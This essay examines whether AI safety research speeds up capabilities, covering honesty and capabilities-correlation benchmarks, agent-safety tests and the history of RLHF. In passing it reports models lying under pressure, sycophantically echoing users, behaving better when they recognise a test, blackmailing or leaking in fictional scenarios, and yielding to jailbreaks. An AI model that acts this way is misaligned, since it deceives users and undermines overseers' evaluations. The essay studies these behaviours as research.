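Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty rather than accuracy, because greater accuracy plainly improves general capabilities. Honesty is distinct from accuracy. A chatbot that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If it has the right answer, Canberra, but says Sydney to please a user, it is accurate but dishonest.

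Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned this distinction into a test in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put a model under pressure to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. They then asked it about the same fact several times in a neutral way, and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie, and scored accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

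Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A developer could therefore not expect to solve dishonesty just by training a larger model. But the negative correlation probably exaggerates the problem. The benchmark cannot detect a lie when a model has no consistent belief, which happens more often with smaller models and may partly explain why some of them score well for honesty.

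Researchers have also found ways to improve honesty without teaching a model new facts. In the MASK study, instructing two Llama 2 models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12 and 9 percentage points. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) instead adjusted the internal activity of seven models as they ran, spreading the adjustment across their layers according to a bell curve. This made six of the seven more honest than either no adjustment or a single-layer adjustment did. The method needs no retraining, but the second step of the test still applies, because the adjustment could affect how well a model does other tasks.

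Even research on honesty can advance capabilities as a side effect. In a series of posts on AI safety, Hendrycks points out that lie detection could uncover knowledge hidden in a model, which someone might then use to get more advanced work out of it. To avoid this, he suggests studying how the model represents truth in general, without trying to extract particular knowledge.

Other safety goals can be split in a similar way. Training a model on people's preferences between summaries or answers, as RLHF does, tends to make it more capable, because people prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather teach models about lasting values such as friendship, knowledge and fairness. In computer security, they favour programs that detect threats over programs that practise breaking into systems.

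Splitting up the goal of human preferences is more controversial than splitting up truthfulness. A critic could argue that ethics is too unsettled to build into a machine, and that people's actual choices are a safer guide than a researcher's list of values. Splitting a goal can also leave out something users need. For example, a perfectly honest model with false beliefs about medicine could still give advice that kills someone.

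### Four ways a safety result can speed up AI

Safety research can speed up AI development by improving models directly, helping other researchers, making products easier to sell, or training people who later work on capabilities.

The two-step test is designed to detect direct improvements. If a method for reducing falsehoods also makes the model better at mathematics, a mathematics test should show it. The test can still miss a direct improvement if the researchers did not measure the ability that improved, or if the improvement appears only in larger models.

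A safety paper may also contain an idea that other people use to build more capable systems, even if its own method has no such effect. One example is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail. A well-known version for image classifiers made them less accurate on ordinary images and took much more computation to train, so it would have passed the two-step test easily. Other researchers later found that a form of adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this a one-off gain with little room for more, but testing the original classifiers could not have revealed it.

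Research that measures dangerous abilities can have the same effect. A tester who finds a better way to get a model to write malware has also shown other people how to do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, rather than testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". The two-step test would miss this too, because the model has not changed. Question 12 of the X-Risk Sheet does ask whether a paper helps other research on general capabilities, but the answer depends on how well its authors can predict how others will use the paper.

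Safety work can also speed up AI development by making AI easier to sell. Companies can sell a reliable agent to hospitals and banks that would have refused an unreliable one, and investors may then pay for larger models. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a military example in their sheet for Neural Cleanse, a method for finding hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Reliable detection could lead armed forces to trust AI more and use it in weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika think the benefits outweigh this risk.

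Developers may also respond to better safeguards by taking more risk, much as a driver with good brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose a company will accept a 2% chance of a serious accident from each new model, and safety researchers find a way to halve the risk at any given level of capability. The company could release the model it had planned at 1% risk, or build a more capable one at 2%. In the discussion of *Notes on Risk Compensation*, one commenter argues that it matters a lot whether the parties agree on how effective extra safety work is. A company that overrates a safeguard could take more risk than it did without one.

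The two-step test misses these commercial effects because they depend on how customers, investors and developers react. The X-Risk Sheet covers them only in question 10, where authors describe any way their work could speed up AI or bring danger closer. These effects are also hard to avoid, since almost any safeguard that works will make a product more attractive.

Finally, safety projects train people. A student who spends three years making language models more honest learns to train large models, run experiments on many chips and work out why those experiments fail. A company could then hire that student to build its next model, and the two-step test would miss this effect even if every paper the student wrote resembled model B. The X-Risk Sheet has no question directly about it. How much this training speeds up AI depends on what the student would have done otherwise. Someone drawn into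 machine learning by a safety fellowship is an extra recruit, but someone who would have joined a capabilities team straight after university has spent three years on safety first.

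## Can the overlap between safety and capabilities be measured?

A researcher can test a single method by measuring safety and capabilities before and after applying it. That test is only useful if the safety benchmark measures something other than capabilities. If more capable models nearly always get higher safety scores, a developer can raise its score just by training a larger model. To find out which safety benchmarks have this weakness, Ren and colleagues calculated a capabilities correlation for each one, a measure of how closely models' safety scores follow their general capabilities.

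### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table that had a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 tests of general capabilities, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.

They first put the tests on a common scale. For each test, they subtracted the average score from each model's score and divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. If the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a score of 75% becomes 1.5. Without this step, a test with widely spread scores would count for more than one on which the models scored similarly.

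They then combined the 12 tests into one capabilities score, using a technique called principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that separates the models as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then

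capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

For the chat models, this single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. The share is high because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. If every pair of tests had the same correlation *r*, the share would be (1 + 11*r*)/12. The actual correlations averaged 0.675, which gives 70%. Unrelated tests would give about 8%. The scores averaged zero and ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

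The last step compares the capabilities scores with the scores on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the models on each measure and checks how similar the two rankings are. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

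Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so they would report 0.8 as 80%. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

### Results for models up to 2024

The models in the study had downloadable weights and came out in 2024 or earlier, so the table describes models far weaker than today's best.

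| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | A language model rates its conversation highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
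| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three jailbreak tests | It resists attempts to get past its safety training | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

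Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general capabilities. As a check, they compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. The correlations were similar, at 83.1% for TruthfulQA and 91.6% for QuALITY, so the high correlations don't depend on their choice of capability tests.

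Benchmarks on the same subject can correlate very differently with capabilities. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has two kinds of question. An ambiguous question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym and then ask who is strong, so the right answer is that we can't tell. The second kind supplies the missing information. The correlation was −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the second kind. BBQ includes the second kind mainly as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

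Tests of adversarial robustness also varied. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to confuse a model to ordinary language questions. Its correlation with capabilities was 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the original questions, so the attacks did little to make it a separate test. The jailbreak tests had negative correlations, even though people defend both kinds of test with similar arguments. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers should measure the overlap instead of arguing about it in the abstract.

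Hendrycks, one of the study's authors, helped to create ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI and WMDP. The results do not all favour the authors' own benchmarks, since ETHICS has one of the highest correlations with capabilities.

### What a negative correlation means

Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models tended to be less safe by that measure.

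WMDP's safety score has a correlation of −87.5% with capabilities, which is as strong a link as 87.5% would be. A strong negative correlation is almost inevitable, because the score falls as a model correctly answers more questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone cause serious harm. This makes WMDP close to an ordinary knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

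The sycophancy result is more informative, because the scoring method does not guarantee it. More capable models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to want. The correlation was almost the same (−65.6%) for base models, which have not had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Ordinary progress seems to have been making this problem worse, which is a good reason for safety researchers to work on it.

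Ren and colleagues say that benchmarks negatively correlated with capabilities are hard to use for safetywashing, because a developer can't raise the score by making a model more capable. But making the model less capable could raise it. For example, a model that answered WMDP's questions at random would look very safe on that benchmark.

The jailbreak results also depend on how developers train their models. Among base models, the correlations were −61.5% and −78.7% for two automated attacks and −79.2% for jailbreaks written by people. All three were much weaker among chat models. A likely explanation is that more capable models are better at carrying out harmful requests, and training them to refuse partly cancels this out.

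### Calibration and the Brier score

Sometimes the overlap comes from the scoring formula. For example, calibration, or having the right amount of confidence, is often measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score is the sum of two parts. If *c* is the stated confidence and *p* is how often the model is right when it states that confidence, then

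Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the calibration error. The second, the refinement term, shrinks as a model's answers become more reliably right. In the example below, each model gives the same confidence for every answer.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers right | Calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
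| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. Model C is overconfident but still has a much better Brier score than A. Anyone who used the Brier score to choose the better-calibrated model would wrongly choose C over A.

Ren and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Brier scores correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while the square root of the calibration error alone correlated 20.1%. For image classifiers on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. These correlations are with accuracy on the same test, not with the combined capabilities score.

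Calibration error was less clearly separate from accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the two had a correlation of 47.9% for chat models. The correlation fell to −7.0% after a standard adjustment to the models' confidence. The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy then stays about the same.

### Agent-safety tests in 2026

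Newer studies suggest that a safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities depends heavily on the scoring rule and the models sampled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues audited four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capabilities by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA.

In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways, and how closely R-Judge tracked capabilities depended on the score used. The average of a model's success rates on harmful and harmless records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, compared with only 0.16 for specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels safe.

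Small samples also gave misleading results. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models but fell to 0.16 when the sample grew to 20. Results from seven models suggested a trade-off between specificity and scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the correlation went from −0.64 for those seven to 0.02 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

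They then compared models from the same developer, adding newer models to bring the total to 41 and using two other safety tests. One test put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and the other used three standard jailbreaks. The table shows the correlation between capabilities and safety within each developer with at least four models.

| Developer | Models | Blackmail and leaking | Jailbreaks |
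|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | 0.26 |

The averages are fairly close to zero mainly because large positive and negative values cancel out, so we can't conclude that capabilities and safety are unrelated within a company. We also can't conclude much about any one company. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so Mistral's −1.00 would occur by chance one time in 24.

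The results suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.3 and o3-mini had similar capabilities scores, but their safety scores on the blackmail and leaking test were 0.19, 0.70 and 0.99. However, MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge better than they measure skill as an agent, so models with similar scores on them could differ in relevant abilities.

Across developers, the correlation between capabilities and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −0.44 among the original 21 models and 0.07 among 19 added later. For jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.08 among the original models and 0.34 in the full sample of 41. Chance could explain both changes. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they describe the whole analysis as exploratory. The results are better evidence that these correlations are unstable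 than for any particular value.

### Benchmarks that share a label but disagree

In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues looked at how safety benchmarks relate to each other. They collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with a term such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with unreliable scoring, which left 48. They then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly.

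Capability benchmarks agreed well, even when they were labelled as testing different abilities. A knowledge test agreed with a reasoning test about as closely as two reasoning tests agreed with each other. This supports using a single capabilities score.

The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe text had correlations near or below zero. The gap was wider among models released from October 2024 onwards (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak older models do not explain it.

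Desai and colleagues warn that this disagreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are bad. A model could treat men and women alike but still favour some nationalities, and two sound tests of bias would then give different results. But the disagreement means there is no single figure for the overlap between safety and capabilities. A researcher could find a strong overlap or none, depending on which bias benchmark they pick.

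The study partly supports the earlier finding that safety benchmarks track capabilities. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other kinds of safety, but the average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04.

The evidence is stronger for some individual benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. A model can get the question about Maria and John wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't show which. Yet BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

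How a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by a language model tended to agree with each other, and that after accounting for this, sharing a label did not predict closer agreement. A model's gender-bias and racial-bias scores on the same benchmark were also much more similar than its gender-bias scores on two different benchmarks.

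In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested the effect of format by giving five models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. The open-ended version made models look 19.6 percentage points safer on a sycophancy benchmark, and on BBQ the difference was 4.8 points. Part of these differences may come from the scoring, because a language model graded the open-ended answers while a simpler program checked the multiple-choice ones. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty range was 0 to 0.88, so we know very little about whether such a score would be reliable.

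The 2024 results also depend on the test's format. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form had a capabilities correlation of 81.2%. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 32.8% for truthfulness alone and 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative. A model that knows little can still avoid stating falsehoods by always replying "I have no comment."

### Low correlations and useless benchmarks

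A low capabilities correlation is not enough to make a safety benchmark worth using. A benchmark that gave each of 26 models a random number would have a correlation between −40% and 40% about 95% of the time, so it would nearly always count as low.

Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, and they say the same of the bias benchmarks with low correlations. They also look at how much scores change as capabilities increase. On MACHIAVELLI, for instance, scores hardly differed between models, which makes the ranking less informative.

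Researchers can fairly easily check whether a benchmark's scores are pure noise by splitting its questions into two halves and seeing whether the models rank in the same order on both. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, AgentHarm and a third benchmark, InjecAgent, and estimated the reliability of the full tests at 0.96 or higher. The low correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU is therefore not just noise.

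But a reliable benchmark can still be useless. A model that labelled every record safe would get a perfect specificity score on R-Judge without detecting any danger. The F1 score, the most common summary of R-Judge results, combines the share of harmful records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. It has the opposite problem, because a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models Wang and colleagues tested.

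AgentHarm has a different weakness, because it counts an agent as safe if the agent tries to do something harmful but fails. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm but the second-lowest score on GPQA, so its safety score may partly reflect incompetence.

Better evidence for a benchmark would be that it predicts another safety result after adjusting for capabilities. AgentHarm did this fairly well, as its adjusted correlation with the separate jailbreak test was 0.72, with an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether models comply with harmful requests, so the correlation doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general, but a random benchmark would be very unlikely to do as well.

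The correlations are also imprecise. For a correlation of 33% across 26 independent models, a standard approximation gives a margin of error from about −8% to 64%. The models in the 2024 study were not independent, because they came from only eight developers and eight of the models were versions of Qwen 1.5, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A benchmark at 33% and another at 45% may not really differ, even though only one is below the threshold.

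### What a safety method changes

The capabilities correlation is calculated across different models, while a safety researcher usually wants to know what a method does to one model. Suppose a new method raised every model's TruthfulQA score by ten points without affecting capabilities. The models would stay in the same order, so the correlation would still be 81.2%. The method would improve safety even though scores on the benchmark correlate closely with capabilities.

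A low correlation doesn't show that a method has no effect on capabilities either. A team could improve a model's resistance to jailbreaks with a training method that also improves its reasoning. The correlation across existing models wouldn't reveal this, so the team would have to measure the model's reasoning before and after training.

The choice of models can also create a correlation. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report a correlation of −41.8% between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks that make tiny changes to an image. Nearly all the classifiers they used had undergone adversarial training, and many were copies of the same few designs trained against attacks of different strengths. Training against stronger attacks usually makes a classifier more robust but less accurate. The negative correlation therefore probably reflects the effect of this training method more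 than a general conflict between accuracy and robustness.

Safety training can similarly weaken a link between capabilities and danger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it, and they scored refusals as wrong answers. The model therefore got a low score for weapons knowledge, although it may have been able to answer some of the questions it refused.

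One solution is to compare methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often not followed such rules. In early work on how image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures, researchers proposed scores that adjusted for a classifier's ordinary accuracy, but later researchers gradually moved to scores that improved along with accuracy. If a benchmark becomes popular, companies will want to report a high score, and training a more capable model may be the easiest way to get one. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer to build the control into the benchmark, as calibration error does.

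This is a good argument about public leaderboards, which compare models that differ in many ways. It is weaker for a paper that tests one method, since reviewers can ask for capability scores before and after applying it. The rule has also survived in some areas. Researchers who work on detecting unusual inputs still commonly compare their methods on the same model, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

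### Problems that larger models seem to solve

Ren and colleagues also use the correlations to suggest what researchers should work on. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that benefit from more of it have tended to overtake clever methods designed for a fixed amount. They argue that safety researchers should probably leave problems that shrink as models become more capable to ordinary progress, and work on those that will remain.

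This is sensible advice for many everyday errors, but the correlation describes only the models in the sample. A problem may shrink among those models and then return in a different form. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved badly much less often than earlier models in Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it was better at recognising that it was being tested. In a correlation based on those scores, that ability would have counted as an improvement in safety.

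Scores on a benchmark can also improve with scale even if the benchmark misses the most important part of a problem. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, and more capable models do so more often, but a model could get a perfect score and still behave badly. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish benchmarks of moral knowledge from benchmarks of how models tend to behave.

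In response to this worry, they recommend recalculating the correlations regularly as training methods change, and they suspect that some older robustness benchmarks did measure something distinct from capabilities before models improved. They also argue that if dangerous alignment failures will persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks are not capturing them.

The second answer is probably right, but it limits what we can conclude from the correlations. If MT-Bench misses the dangerous failures, its correlation of 78.7% gives us no reason to think that larger models will fix them. As Ren and colleagues state, the advice to move on to other problems applies only where a benchmark captures the problem well. Someone has to establish this separately for each benchmark.

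### Benchmarks and research agendas

A benchmark's correlation with capabilities is also weak evidence about the research agenda that uses it. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA and QuALITY closely track capabilities, and they suggest that many methods for scalable oversight are repackaged ways to make models more capable. But scalable oversight researchers often use these question sets to test whether a weak judge can reach the right answer with help from a stronger system that it can't fully check.

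Suppose a judge answers 50% of difficult questions correctly alone and 65% after hearing two stronger models debate, while the stronger models answer 90% correctly alone. The benefit of the debate is the judge's gain of 15 percentage points. GPQA's capabilities correlation is based on each model's accuracy without debate, so it doesn't measure that gain.

Ren and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that people hope to apply scalable oversight to distinct safety problems, but say that current evaluations don't separate those problems from general capabilities. They also note that some researchers now use the term for methods that mainly improve mathematical reasoning. These are reasonable criticisms of how people evaluate the agenda and use its name, but showing that the methods themselves mostly improve capabilities would require testing their effects on models.

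The 2024 study also leaves out several areas, including interpretability and the detection of unusual inputs, because they had no well-established benchmarks. Interpretability is the largest topic in recent counts of safety papers, so the finding that about half of safety benchmarks track capabilities does not mean that half of safety research does.

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, for machine-learning research, as a set of goals that researchers can separate from general capabilities by measurement. Under this definition, whether a problem counts as safety would depend on which benchmarks exist and which models researchers compare. Detecting hidden aims, for example, is hard to score, so it could be important and distinct from capabilities long before anyone could calculate a correlation for it.

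## Where has safety research advanced capabilities, and by how much?

To tell whether a line of safety research made AI systems more capable, we have to trace what researchers invented and who used it, then estimate what developers would have done without it. A correlation between benchmarks can't show this. RLHF is the most important case, because it began as safety research and became a standard part of training chatbots.

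### The origins of RLHF

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. This works well for games with a score, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly. With a crude formula, the program may score highly without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected this difficulty with wider concerns about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They proposed learning the reward from people instead, using three processes that run at the same time:

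1. The program acts so as to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena also uses. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

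P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

The team tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. On some tasks the program did better than one trained on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make it work with deep learning on much harder tasks. Other researchers were therefore already close to RLHF, though none had shown that it was practical at this scale.

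### From games to chatbots

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

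They called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was much better at doing what people asked, though it did not know more than GPT-3. When someone asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with more ideas for stories, while the largest InstructGPT model began the story.

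That largest version had 175 billion weights, like GPT-3. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt contained examples to follow. They also preferred its answers about 73% of the time to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning clearly added to the improvement. Fine-tuning it took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that further alignment work was more cost-effective than training a larger model, at least for their customers' tasks.

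However, the first versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the last stage of InstructGPT's training recovered much of the loss, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on some of the tests.

InstructGPT's gain in usefulness was mostly in tasks that ordinary benchmarks didn't cover, so a reviewer who measured safety and general capabilities before and after the training would have found little to worry about. The model invented information about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to use only the text supplied (21% against 41%), and its benchmark scores were about the same or slightly lower. But the benchmarks mostly consisted of classification and question answering, which were only about 18%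 of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming were about 57%.

Some of that gain had nothing to do with safety. A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following harmful ones. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but when told to be toxic, its outputs were far more toxic than GPT-3's.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods as InstructGPT apart from slight differences in data collection. Developers had been able to use the underlying models for almost a year. ChatGPT offered one through a free chat window and became one of the fastest-growing products in history. Google and Microsoft responded by competing harder to release their own chatbots.

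### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Two months later Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers could hardly work on the harder problems of alignment until someone had put a basic solution into practice. Proposals such as debate need the same components, particularly a reward learned from an expensive human judge. It is also easier to show how RLHF fails by building it than by predicting its failures.

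Christiano accepts that RLHF made AI more useful, but thinks it had little effect on the pace of progress. He argues that developers could have got fairly close to the same results by having models imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. In his view, if nobody had developed it, the public would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment might then have risen more abruptly.

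In a footnote, Christiano guesses that this work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

A commenter named Oliver disagreed strongly, arguing that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. Oliver added that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. If RLHF was bound to come soon, Oliver argued, well-funded rivals had been surprisingly slow to try it.

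Christiano replied that GPT-3 had already improved a great deal by the time of ChatGPT, and that a convenient chat window mattered more than RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT mainly revealed how good language models already were, which people would have discovered by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought the $10 billion figure was far too high until he learned that Oliver was counting all spending on AI, which Oliver put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano was then willing to accept an increase of 2–5%.

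The two ended up closer than they began, but they were estimating different things.

| Who | Cause | Powerful AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–20 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Oliver | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8–16 weeks |

Oliver attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies at least 4–8 weeks for RLHF alone. His figure is higher partly because he counted money that ChatGPT attracted as three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, since he expected more of it to go directly towards building general AI. All of these numbers are guesses by people who had already taken a side.

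The most useful evidence concerns how well the alternatives to RLHF worked. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. Christiano saw comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference, while another commenter found the earlier model clearly worse at conversation. The two models may have differed in other ways, so even a careful comparison would not have isolated the effect of RLHF.

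Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a better test when it began insulting and threatening users in February 2023. Oliver thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as proof that the alternatives to RLHF were commercially useless. Others replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent terrible ones. If so, average scores would understate its importance to a company worried about embarrassment.

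RLHF almost certainly made AI products more useful and attracted money to the field. It is much less clear how long progress would have been delayed without it. The method itself would probably have arrived a year or two later at most, because earlier papers had already explored learning from preferences, and a chatbot that follows instructions had obvious commercial value. AI as a whole would have been delayed much less, because companies would have kept building larger models and buying more chips.

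Christiano thinks the better argument for harm is that people worried about safety helped to train language models at all. This matches the concern that safety projects train people who then advance capabilities, but the accounts of RLHF don't let us measure that effect separately.

### Scalable oversight and mathematical reasoning

RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Jan Leike, who worked on both RLHF papers and later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale." Scalable oversight is meant to solve this problem. One approach, process supervision, is to check each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer.

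From the start, researchers had more than one reason to supervise reasoning. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a study of how language models answer scientific questions, gives two separate reasons for breaking a task into steps, better performance and easier supervision, and tries to balance them.

The best-known experiment is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The model scores a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a solution with five steps at 95% each would score about 77%. For comparison, they trained another model only on whether the final answer was right.

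The researchers then had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. Using scores from the process reward model, the system solved 78% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% using scores from the model trained on final answers. The same model wrote the solutions in both cases, so the gain came from better selection.

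Lightman and colleagues also gave safety reasons for the method. People can follow reasoning more easily when each step has been checked, and the training rewards reasoning that people approve of. Training on final answers alone can reward a model for reaching the right answer by a bad argument. Because their safer method also performed better, they said it had a negative alignment tax.

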